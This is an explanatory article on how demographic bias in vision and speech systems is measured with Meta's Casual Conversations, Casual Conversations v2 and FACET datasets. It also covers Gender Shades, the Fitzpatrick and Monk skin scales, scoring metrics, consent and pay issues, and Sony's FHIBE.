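# Meta's fairness datasets: Casual Conversations and FACET

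## How demographic bias in AI systems is measured

Researchers use three Meta datasets, Casual Conversations, Casual Conversations v2 and FACET, to check whether computer vision and speech systems work equally well for different groups of people. Facebook AI's Red Team made Casual Conversations in 2021, before the company renamed itself Meta, from videos of paid participants in the United States. A Meta AI team made Casual Conversations v2 in 2023 from videos of participants in seven countries, with labels for eleven attributes. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, made FACET the same year by adding labels to existing photographs.

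To test a model for bias with such a dataset, a researcher scores it on the same task for people from two groups. The difference between the scores is the performance disparity. Most of the difficulty is in finding the people and deciding which group each person belongs to.

### What an average hides

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of this kind, predates all three datasets. It examined commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female". Two existing sets of test faces were unsuitable because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin, so a program could score well on either set even if it failed badly on dark skin.

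So they built their own set, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations sit near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type. Annotators, the people who label the images, judged gender from the name, the title and the photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru then broke down the errors by skin and gender together (all figures are percentages):

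| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's row shows how an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. The overall rate is the average of the four group rates, weighted by group size. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so their 20.8% error rate adds only 4.4 percentage points to the total. That is about 70% of all Microsoft's errors, but a customer who saw only "93.7% accurate" could not have known this. The same software would have scored even higher on a test set with fewer darker-skinned women.

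Differences in photo quality could have contributed to the gap in error rates, because the European portraits were sharper than many of the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament had members of every skin type. All of the errors Microsoft's program made there were on darker-skinned women. They cautioned that the test cannot isolate the effect of skin tone, because dark skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the programs' training data.

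By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and in a repeat of the test their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

The problem appears to persist in newer work. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. One of them, InsightFace, correctly classified only 12.3% of the "unhappy" women produced by a recent image generator, while InsightFace's accuracy on men never fell below 72.5%. These faces are synthetic, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

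Face recognition, which matches one photograph to another, is a different task with its own disparities. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2019 that the rate of false positives (matches between two different people) often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists error rates by age, sex and region of birth for each algorithm that developers submit. It also reports that bad lighting makes algorithms miss true matches, whereas false matches differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, sometimes because the training data included too few people from a group.

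Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports tests of the facial recognition search tool for Britain's national police database. At a lower accuracy setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The Home Office said in a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database that it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to mistaken matches as of March 2026.

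### Where the faces came from

These breakdowns require a record of each person's age, gender or skin tone, which ordinary image collections rarely include. For years, researchers had to rely on datasets that others had built for other purposes.

*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the face datasets commonly used to measure demographic bias. UTKFace, built to model how faces age, contains more than 20,000 faces from the web and older datasets, covering ages 0 to 116, two genders and five ethnic groups. FairFace was designed to balance seven racial groups, but its 108,501 images also came from the internet. MORPH, also created to study ageing, consists of 55,134 police mugshots of 13,617 people.

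Mugshots appeal to researchers because the police know a good deal about the person pictured. But sources disagree about the gender labels in MORPH, a mugshot dataset. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, the paper that introduced the first Casual Conversations, trace the labels to government identity documents, while Porgali and colleagues describe them as manually assigned. Only 15.4% of the people in MORPH's non-commercial version are women. Hazirbas and colleagues note that an ethics board approved the collection, but people under arrest can't easily refuse to be photographed.

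The web images raise a broader consent problem. Many people who scraped images relied on Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their pictures. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, point out that such a licence covers only the copyright, not the consent of the person pictured. Illinois law requires that person's consent for biometric data even when the image is public. Andrews and colleagues read European data protection law as also requiring freely given and informed consent for faces, although they acknowledge that consent is not the only legal basis for using data.

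Withdrawing from a scraped dataset is also hard. FFHQ, a large set of scraped faces, has an opt-out, but it is of little use to people who do not know they are in the dataset. Datasets made for fairness research have used scraped images too. Andrews and colleagues cite a survey of 28 vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021, of which only eight were made for that purpose. Seven of those eight were about people, and their makers scraped all seven from the web without asking the people pictured, which is awkward for research on whether systems treat people fairly.

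### Self-reported and perceived labels

Scraping also means that annotators have to guess traits such as age, because they can't ask the people in the photographs. These guesses are called perceived labels, to distinguish them from self-reported labels, which the people shown provide themselves.

Self-reported labels matter most when a model makes the same mistake as an annotator. Suppose a woman of 45 looks 30 to most people. If the annotator labels her as 30 and a model predicts 30, the prediction is scored as correct. Only her own answer reveals the error. The same can happen with gender, and the stakes are higher for transgender and non-binary people, whom a model and an annotator may both misgender. Hazirbas and colleagues made this argument for asking participants directly about their age and gender.

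Self-report has its own weaknesses. It requires contact with each person, which is expensive. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, observe that the resulting datasets also tend to be very "clean", unlike the images that models process in use. People can choose only from the categories that the form's designers thought of. Their answers may also describe something that isn't visible in the image, which makes those answers a poor guide to why a detector missed them.

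Perceived labels record how people look to annotators, so they are suited to measuring how a system reacts to appearance. They are also the only option for existing photographs. The annotators for *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) recorded "perceived gender presentation" because nobody can tell a person's gender from a picture. A disparity based on such labels is between people who look a certain way to the annotators, and it would be a mistake to report it as a gap between men and women.

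Both Casual Conversations teams had annotators label skin tone, even though the participants were available to do it themselves. People are not very good at rating their own skin tone, and a camera responds to the light that reaches it regardless of how people describe themselves.

### Two scales for skin

For a long time, annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale to label skin tone. It dates from 1975, when doctors used it to set doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the scale had four types until a 1988 revision added two for darker skin. Doctors determine a patient's type by asking how their skin reacts to sun, which an annotator working from a photograph cannot do.

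Because of its history, the Fitzpatrick scale has three types for white skin, two for brown skin and one for black skin. Hazirbas and colleagues raised this objection even though they used the scale. A test with these labels can distinguish pale skin from slightly less pale skin, but it puts a very wide range of dark skin into one group. If a model works on medium-dark skin and fails on the darkest, the group's average can hide the failure, just as an overall average can.

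Howard and colleagues found a worse fault when they measured the skin of 345 volunteers with a handheld colour meter and compared the readings with the volunteers' own Fitzpatrick answers. Lightness changed relatively little from one type to the next, and type was more closely related to self-reported race than to measured lightness.

The Monk scale, developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten skin tones, with more range among the darker ones than the Fitzpatrick scale. It classifies skin by colour, and annotators pick the nearest match. FACET uses it instead of Fitzpatrick for these reasons, and Casual Conversations v2 has labels on both scales.

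Schumann and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the Monk Skin Tone scale. They photographed 19 people in good and bad light and collected 25 ratings per image, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are noise. The correlation within each region ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people.

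Ratings differed by region, however. In a smaller trial with professional photographers, those in India placed one subject around tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same subject around 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total. Most of the team worked at Google, and Monk, a co-author, supplied the reference answers, so independent evidence would be useful.

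In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated the skin tone of 1,000 people. They chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time but came within one tone 88% of the time, compared with 28% for two people picking at random. The intraclass correlation was still very high, at 0.939, because it depends on how well raters distinguish very light people from very dark ones, and the sample was spread evenly, with 100 people at each tone. Exact agreement is a stricter measure, and the low rate suggests that a gap between tone 4 and tone 5 means little by itself.

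The Monk scale covers a wider range of skin tones than Fitzpatrick, but it does not produce better agreement between annotators. *Skin Deep* (2023) compared the two and found that agreement depended on whether annotators saw a whole face or only a patch of skin, not on the scale. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) reports that raters also gave the same photograph different Fitzpatrick types on different occasions.

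One objection to both datasets is that uncontrolled photographs cannot measure skin tone. Howard and colleagues concluded this after finding that estimates of skin lightness from different pictures of the same person varied widely unless the camera and surroundings were controlled. Their conclusion seems right if the aim is to measure the skin itself, but Schumann and colleagues want to record the tone that viewers perceive, and a photograph with several raters may be good enough for that. Researchers usually guard against labelling errors by merging neighbouring tones into broad bands. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, grouped six skin types into "lighter" and "darker" to reduce the effect of errors of one step.

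### The scores

Once the groups are chosen, evaluators decide what to count. Yes-or-no tasks have two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. If a detector flags 100 videos as fake and 90 of them are, its precision is 90%. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. If there were 120 fakes and the detector caught those 90, its recall is 75%.

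Precision and recall are easy to mix up, and *Gender Shades* seems to have done so. Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is another name for precision. But Microsoft's group errors average out to 6.3% only if each is the share of that group's own faces that the program got wrong, which is one minus recall. The finding holds either way, but a reader comparing it with a later study should know which quantity is in the table.

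Speech recognition errors are measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of a 20-word sentence has one wrong word, one missing word and one added word, the word error rate is 3/20, or 15%.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how accurately a model outlines a person. It is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 square pixels each share 50, their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Many tests count a detection only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so they would count the predicted box in this example as a miss, even though the model detected a person.

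## Casual Conversations (2021): videos of paid participants in the United States

Facebook recorded the videos in Casual Conversations for another project. Strickland (2019), in *Facebook AI Launches Its Deepfake Detection Challenge*, describes a casting call for people of all types to look into a webcam or phone camera and say mundane things. The participants stood in bedrooms, hallways and back yards and talked about subjects such as junk food and arts education. Facebook then used software to put their faces on other people's heads, making altered videos known as deepfakes. The company ran a public contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, to find programs that could tell the deepfakes from real videos.

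Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that Facebook filmed 3,426 people but had the time and computing power to use only 960 of them in the challenge. They were already considering releasing the unaltered recordings. Facebook AI's Red Team published most of these in April 2021 as Casual Conversations, which contains 45,186 videos, each about a minute long, of 3,011 adults in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond.

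Participants gave their own age and gender. For gender they could choose "male", "female" or "other". Only 0.1% of them, about three people, chose "other".

Eight annotators judged each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, although the scale is biased towards lighter skin. A confident vote counted as one and an uncertain vote as half, and the type with the highest total became the label. Three confident votes for type V would beat five uncertain votes for type IV. The annotators worked from frames of about 15 videos per person, often in different light, which should make their labels more consistent than labels based on one photograph. Types I and II, types III and IV, and types V and VI each cover about a third of the participants. The split between individual types is much less even, and people with type I skin supply only about 4% of the recorded speech.

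Annotators also marked which videos had dim lighting. For some tests, Hazirbas and colleagues used a smaller set of 6,022 videos (two per person, one dim and one bright where possible).

### Consent, pay and licence

According to Dolhansky and colleagues, the participants consented to being filmed, to appearing in a machine learning dataset and to having software manipulate their faces to make deepfakes. Several earlier deepfake datasets had used YouTube videos of public figures who had not given such consent.

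Reusing the recordings to test for bias depends on a broader permission, which Hazirbas and colleagues describe as permission to use the participants' likenesses "for improving AI". On the dataset's web page, *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021), Meta states that everyone opted in to machine learning uses. That wording is broad enough to cover a bias test, but it is unclear whether anyone told the participants that annotators would later grade their skin colour. Participants can ask Meta to remove their videos by writing to an address on the page.

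Facebook paid the participants, but the two research papers and the web page don't say how much. Press reports give only the budget for the whole challenge. Fortune (2019) put the initial funding at $10 million, which also had to cover research grants and prizes. Engadget reported that Facebook spent around that much and hired more than 3,500 actors. Even if all the money had gone to the actors, they would have received less than $2,900 each on average.

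Under the licence, users may test models against the labels but may not train models on them. They may not, for example, use the labels to build a program that guesses people's age or skin tone. Meta's launch announcement, *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021), called the dataset "purely for model measurement", but the dataset page also allows training on the videos if the developer leaves out the labels.

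### Deepfake detectors

The Red Team first used the labels to check the winners of the deepfake challenge. Facebook had ranked the entries on 10,000 clips that the entrants never saw, half of them fake. Hazirbas and colleagues matched 4,945 of those clips to people in Casual Conversations and broke down the top five programs' scores by age, gender, skin type and lighting.

The main score was log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For each clip, a detector gives a probability that it is fake. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer, the loss for that clip is −ln *p*, and the log-loss is the average over all clips. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every clip a 50% probability scores 0.69.

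| Detector | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov (overall winner) | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

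Seferbekov's score of 0.147 on type I is the same as that of a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 86%. The score of 0.265 on type VI corresponds to a probability of 77%.

Hazirbas and colleagues concluded that all five detectors have a large bias towards lighter skin, but the log-loss scores support a weaker claim. Every detector did worse on skin type VI than on type I, but every detector did better on type IV than on type III, so none got steadily worse as skin got darker. Seferbekov, WM and NTechLab did worst on types V and VI, but Eighteen Years Old did about as well on type V as on type II, and The Medics did worst on type III.

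The groups are also small, because Dolhansky and colleagues made this part of the test from recordings of only 260 people. If those people had the same mix of skin types as the whole dataset, about ten had type I skin, and one or two unusual faces could considerably change the figures in that column.

The false alarms, in which a detector classified a real video as fake, are better evidence. People with skin types V and VI made up about a third of participants but accounted for between 42% and 50% of each detector's false alarms. All five detectors wrongly flagged the same 38 real videos, and 19 of these showed people with type V or VI skin, compared with about 13 expected from their share of participants. That excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the 19 videos may show the same person. Hazirbas and colleagues also calculated a version of precision that counts each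 false alarm many times, because real videos vastly outnumber deepfakes online. On that measure, all five detectors scored lowest on types V and VI.

So the main danger to darker-skinned people seems to be that a detector labels a genuine video of them as fake. In its announcement, Meta described the opposite problem, that detectors had difficulty spotting fake videos of people with darker skin.

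Hazirbas and colleagues note that the entrants never had the skin labels, so they could not check for this while building their programs. In April 2022 Meta published a list matching the challenge clips to Casual Conversations videos, so other developers can now run the test on their own detectors.

### Gender and age classifiers

Hazirbas and colleagues also tested three programs that estimate gender and age from a face. They took 100 images of the face from each video and used the program's most frequent answer for gender and its median answer for age. The precision scores for gender, in per cent, were:

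| Program | Overall | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi & Hassner | 39.42 | 47.51 | 56.81 | 55.97 | 53.97 | 35.89 | 35.30 |
| LMTCNN | 41.56 | 50.38 | 58.64 | 58.22 | 55.85 | 38.62 | 39.68 |
| LightFace | 44.12 | 55.73 | 62.39 | 61.12 | 61.81 | 41.90 | 41.66 |

They read this as a drop of more than 20% on darker skin. LightFace's overall score of 44.12 is odd, though, because its six skin-type scores average about 54, and weighting them by group size barely changes that. The scores also drop sharply between types IV and V. In all three programs, types V and VI score about two-thirds as high as types II to IV.

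The nearly empty "other" category could produce both oddities. A common way to calculate precision over several classes is to average the precision of each class, however few people it contains. These programs can answer only "male" or "female", so their precision on "other" would count as zero. Suppose a program has a precision of 62% on both answers. In a group where nobody has the label "other", its average is 62%. If the group includes just one such person, the average falls to (62 + 62 + 0)/3, or 41%. LightFace's scores show a similar drop, from 61.81 on type IV to 41.90 on type V.

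The scores by age also fit this explanation. LightFace scored about 44 and 45 on the two younger groups and 60 on people aged 46 and over, as expected if nobody in the oldest group had the label "other". The overall score includes the three or so people with that label, which would explain why it is so low.

If this is what happened, multiplying the scores for types V and VI by 1.5 undoes the effect. The gap between lighter and darker skin then disappears for LightFace and LMTCNN and shrinks to about two points for Levi & Hassner. This explanation is an inference from the published tables, because Hazirbas and colleagues do not say how they averaged precision. Checking it would require their scoring code. For now, the reported drop is poor evidence that these programs were worse at judging the gender of darker-skinned people.

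For age, overall precision ranged from 38% for Levi & Hassner to 54% for LightFace. Most of the differences between skin types were a few points, with no similar sharp drop.

### Speech recognition

The original release had no transcripts, so nobody could easily use it to test speech recognition. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, had people transcribe all 846 hours. They then cut out the interviewers and bystanders, which left 573 hours of the participants' own speech, and ran four of Facebook's recognisers on it. One had learned from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and the others from social media videos. The word error rates, in per cent, were:

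| Recogniser's training data | Overall | Women | Men | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 34.3 | 31.8 | 37.1 | 16 |
| 14,000 hours of video | 13.9 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 37 |
| Over 2 million hours of video | 9.8 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 32 |
| Over 2 million hours of video, larger model | 8.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 33 |

The relative gap is one group's word error rate divided by the other's, minus one. For the recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of video, it is 16.3/11.9 − 1 = 0.37, so the error rate was 37% higher for men than for women. The relative gap can grow while the difference in percentage points shrinks. The audiobook recogniser's error rate was 5.3 percentage points higher for men, a relative gap of 16%, while the largest model's was 2.4 points higher, a relative gap of a third.

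To check whether such gaps were due to chance in who took part, Liu and colleagues resampled the speakers. They drew people at random from each group, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original group, then recalculated the relative gap. They repeated this many times (1,000 in their example) and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the range excluded zero, they counted the gap as statistically significant. Drawing whole speakers instead of single sentences matters because one person with a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent can cause hundreds of errors.

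The gap between men and women was significant for all four recognisers, and there was no clear gap by age. Results by skin type were less consistent. The audiobook recogniser's error rate was 27.5% on type I and 37.5% on type V, but both models trained on 2 million hours of video did worst on type III.

Liu and colleagues used the skin tone label because it was available and because skin tone may be correlated with something that affects how well a speech recogniser works. They do not think skin tone itself has an effect. Accent is an obvious candidate for the correlated factor, but Facebook had not asked participants where they came from.

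To see whether training on more of this kind of speech would close the gaps, Liu and colleagues gave two of the recognisers extra training on 248 hours of Casual Conversations and tested them on other recordings from the dataset. The error rate of the recogniser originally trained on 14,000 hours of video fell from 11.8% to 8.1%. Its relative gap between men and women barely changed, from 45% to 42%, and its largest gap between skin types went from 30% to 33%. For the other recogniser, originally trained on over 2 million hours, the relative gap between men and women widened from 37% to 42%. The extra training still helped men. In the first recogniser, errors fell by about the same proportion for both sexes, so the difference between them shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 2.8.

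Outside researchers may not be allowed to repeat this experiment, because Meta's dataset page now lists the transcripts among the labels, and its licence summary bars training any model with the labels.

### Reception and later use

Biometric Update's *Facebook wants to build trust in AI with its Casual Conversations dataset* said that asking participants their age and gender made the data considerably more valuable to developers, but noted that they had only three genders to choose from. VentureBeat called the dataset "far from a perfect benchmark" because of the limited gender options and because Facebook had not recorded where participants were originally from. Facebook had acknowledged both shortcomings in its announcement, and the successor dataset has a wider list of genders and participants from seven countries. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Facebook would encourage its teams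 to use the dataset but would not require them to.

Outside researchers soon used the dataset to test face detectors, which are programs that find faces in pictures. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured detectors' errors on images with added noise or blur. On Casual Conversations, dim lighting roughly doubled the odds of an error. The odds were 46% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest, and about 10% higher for darker skin. Casual Conversations was the only one of the study's four datasets with skin type and lighting in the analysis, so the researchers could compare the two effects only there. A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), covered three commercial and three academic detectors and took 21,444 of its 66,662 images from Casual Conversations.

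*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that process text, images and sound: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen 2.5 Omni. Newer models have since overtaken them. On still images from Casual Conversations, all four identified gender correctly 95% to 99% of the time. The faces are evidently not hard to classify, which makes the 2021 precision scores of around 40% seem even stranger. But these models are far more capable than the 2021 programs, and the paper does not break down gender accuracy by skin type, so this result doesn't show whether the reported drop on darker skin was real.

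Age was harder to estimate. Depending on the model, between 33% and 54% of answers overall were within five years of the person's age. For people aged 70 and over, the figure was 8% for Qwen and 40% for Gemini.

Elobaid also asked the models to name each person's Fitzpatrick type and counted answers that were one type off as correct. Gemini was right 90% of the time. Qwen was right 51% of the time, almost entirely because it answered "type III" for 96% of the images, which counted as correct for people with type II, III or IV skin. Its accuracy for people with type VI skin was 2.5%.

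## Casual Conversations v2 (2023): seven countries and eleven attributes

The first Casual Conversations had three gender options and participants from only five American cities. Before recording a successor, researchers at Meta AI and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology read government forms, survey guidelines and earlier studies to see how others sort people into groups. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022) reports the results and proposes ten categories for the new dataset.

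Meta's researchers wanted the gender options to include more people without tiring participants with dozens of choices. They settled on cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman and non-binary, plus a blank box and "prefer not to say". ("Cis" means that someone's gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth.) They left out race because countries define it differently, and argued that skin tone, language and location would serve most of the same purpose. They also left out facial expressions because people in different cultures show the same emotion differently, so annotators could easily misread them.

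The released dataset leaves out parts of the plan. The review's list of common languages included Arabic, Mandarin, French and Swahili, but nobody speaks these in the videos. The review also proposed a label for dim lighting, which had proved useful for testing face detectors in the first dataset, but the published labels for v2 cover only the weather and whether the person was indoors.

### The videos and labels

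Porgali and colleagues at Meta AI released the dataset in March 2023. It contains 674 hours of recordings, in 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid adults from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. For a little under half of that time, participants read from a translation of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, so researchers can compare speakers of a language on the same words. In the rest, they answer one of five questions, such as how they spend their weekends.

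Participants reported seven attributes: age, gender, language or dialect, location, disability, physical adornments (such as glasses, make-up or tattoos) and physical attributes (such as hair type or eye colour). Annotators labelled the other four: skin tone, voice pitch, activity and recording setup. They rated skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. They labelled activity second by second, noting what the person was doing, such as sitting or walking, and how much of the body was visible.

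Annotators classified voices as low, average or high in pitch from the audio alone. Seeing that a speaker was a woman might have led them to call her voice high. This precaution has limits, because voices also reveal gender. When Elobaid gave v2 recordings to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model identified the speaker's gender correctly 99.6% of the time, and human annotators could presumably guess it fairly often too.

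### Consent, pay and licence

The participants agreed that Meta could use their data to assess the fairness of AI models, a more specific permission than the first dataset's "for improving AI". Every personal question was optional. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023), adds that people could answer some questions in their own words and in their preferred language. It is unclear how many people skipped a question. The dataset's web page, Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), gives a count of 5,567, the total number of participants, for every self-reported attribute, including disability.

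Participants may withdraw at any time by writing to an e-mail address on the dataset's web page. But the paper, the announcement and the web page do not explain what happens to copies that researchers have already downloaded. This omission matters more than it did for the first dataset, because the new labels link a person's face and voice to their disabilities.

Outside companies collected the videos. Meta's paper, announcement and web page don't name these companies, describe how they recruited participants or give the pay in any of the seven countries. Without pay figures, outsiders can't tell whether the pay was fair, or whether it was so high by local standards that poorer people would have found it hard to refuse.

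The rules on training are confusing. Porgali and colleagues write that developers may train models on the dataset but may not use the labels for age, gender, disability, adornments or physical attributes. That seems to permit training on the skin tone labels. But Matias and colleagues, who wanted to build a skin tone classifier, read the licence as forbidding training and used v2 only for testing. Meta's web page is also unclear, since one line permits some training "without using provided annotations" and another permits training on certain labels. In June 2026 the page still listed the dataset as open access, subject to the licence.

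### Who is missing

Most participants are under 40. The median age is 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and India has a much higher ratio of men to women than the other countries. If a model does worse on Indian participants than on American ones, age or gender could be the reason, so researchers need to compare people of the same age and gender before they attribute the gap to country.

The seven countries also leave out much of the world, including all of Africa and Europe. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) calculated that 49.8% of the videos come from Asia, 42.5% from Latin America and 7.7% from the United States.

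Matias and colleagues found that v2 has few people at Monk tone 1 or at tones 6 to 10. The lack of African participants probably helps explain this shortage. The Monk scale's main attraction is its range among darker tones, but v2 provides the least evidence about those tones.

### Speech in six languages

Porgali and colleagues did not test any models, so the first results had to come from other papers. Elobaid had the same four models that were tested on the first dataset transcribe 120 v2 recordings in each of six languages. Elobaid reports word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate. Converted back to word error rates, in per cent, the results were:

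| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11 | 18 | 44 | 29 |
| Portuguese | 13 | 31 | 44 | 31 |
| English | 15 | 48 | 39 | 34 |
| Tagalog | 16 | 32 | 76 | 98 |
| Indonesian | 18 | 23 | 57 | 100 |
| Hindi | 22 | 32 | 79 | 100 |

Gemini was the most accurate in every language, but its error rate for Hindi was about twice its rate for Spanish. Phi's transcripts were usable in only three of the six languages. Researchers could not have found either problem with the first dataset, which was recorded in American cities.

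Gemma's poor score in English is partly due to the script, a passage from *The Idiot* about a train approaching Petersburg. Gemma transcribed 19.2% of the English recordings in Russian. Those transcripts don't explain the whole score, because even if every word in them was wrong, the error rate on the other recordings would be around 36%. A famous novel is also an odd choice for a speech test, because a model may have been trained on the passage and be able to fill in words it failed to recognize.

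Elobaid also asked the models to guess age from the voice. Gemini came within five years for 95% of speakers aged 18 to 29, but for only 10% to 26% of speakers in the older groups. Elobaid used the same number of recordings from each age group. Gemini's average accuracy would have been much higher on the whole dataset, where young people are the majority.

On still images, Phi identified gender correctly for 95% of faces in the first dataset but only 49% in v2, no better than chance, while the other three models stayed at 94% or above. A drop this large looks more like a technical fault in the test than a failure on faces from outside the United States, but Elobaid does not explain it, so the cause is unclear.

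### Faces, skin tone and deepfakes

Meta researchers Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, tested several versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and a newer model called BLIP-2. They cropped the faces from both Casual Conversations datasets and had each model choose the best labels from a standard list of 1,000 objects and animals, with "people" and "face" added. They counted a result as harmful if most of the model's top five choices came from a set of 20 labels (18 kinds of primate, plus "pig" and "cockroach").

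On v2, the average rate across the models was 72.9% for people with the darkest Fitzpatrick type and 21.6% for people with lighter skin. BLIP-2's rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. Hazirbas and colleagues summarise this as a risk four to seven times higher for darker skin, although their figures give ratios of about 3.4 and 6.6. For 245 people, every video got a harmful result, so a single badly lit recording can't explain those cases.

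The test probably overstates the overall rates for ordinary use, because nearly all the labels on the list were objects or animals. But the same list applied to everyone, so it doesn't explain why the models labeled dark-skinned people as apes and pigs so much more often. Gender had no such consistent effect. One version of CLIP gave harmful results for 57.5% of cis women and 27.5% of cis men, while BLIP-2 did worse on men. The team had to merge transgender and non-binary participants into one group because there were so few of them, which lost some of the distinctions in the list of genders.

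Matias and colleagues used v2 to test skin tone classifiers on unfamiliar images. Their own classifier chose the exact Monk tone for about a quarter of the v2 images and came within one tone for 71%, compared with 87% on their own test set. The best earlier ten-tone classifier came within one tone for only 47% of the v2 images, so neither is accurate enough yet to replace human annotators.

Porgali and colleagues also suggested using v2 to test deepfake detectors. The dataset contains no deepfakes, so on its own it can be used only to measure how often a detector wrongly flags real videos. Researchers also have other data to choose from. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, compares detectors by gender and skin tone on a collection of 1.3 million faces, then tests them separately on four of the collection's sources, which include Facebook's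 2020 challenge data but not v2.

### Sony's FHIBE

In November 2025 Sony AI published a rival dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Nature*. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and 44.7% of the images come from Africa. Jerone Andrews and Dora Zhao, who had criticised the use of scraped photographs two years earlier, were on the team.

Sony also hired outside companies to find people, but Xiang and colleagues published the rules those companies had to follow. The consent form was written to comply with European data protection law and explained how others would use the pictures, including to process biometric data. Participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the form. The companies could not pay people to recruit their friends or help them through the sign-up, in case this put pressure on them. Anyone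 who withdraws keeps their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible. Sony also collected information on disability but released only totals, whereas Meta attached it to each person's videos.

Participants had to be paid at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time the task took, and the median payment was 12 times that minimum. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for checking, legal work and a data platform. Only about a third of the images passed the checks, so each published photograph cost about $74, not counting the time of the 25 staff involved.

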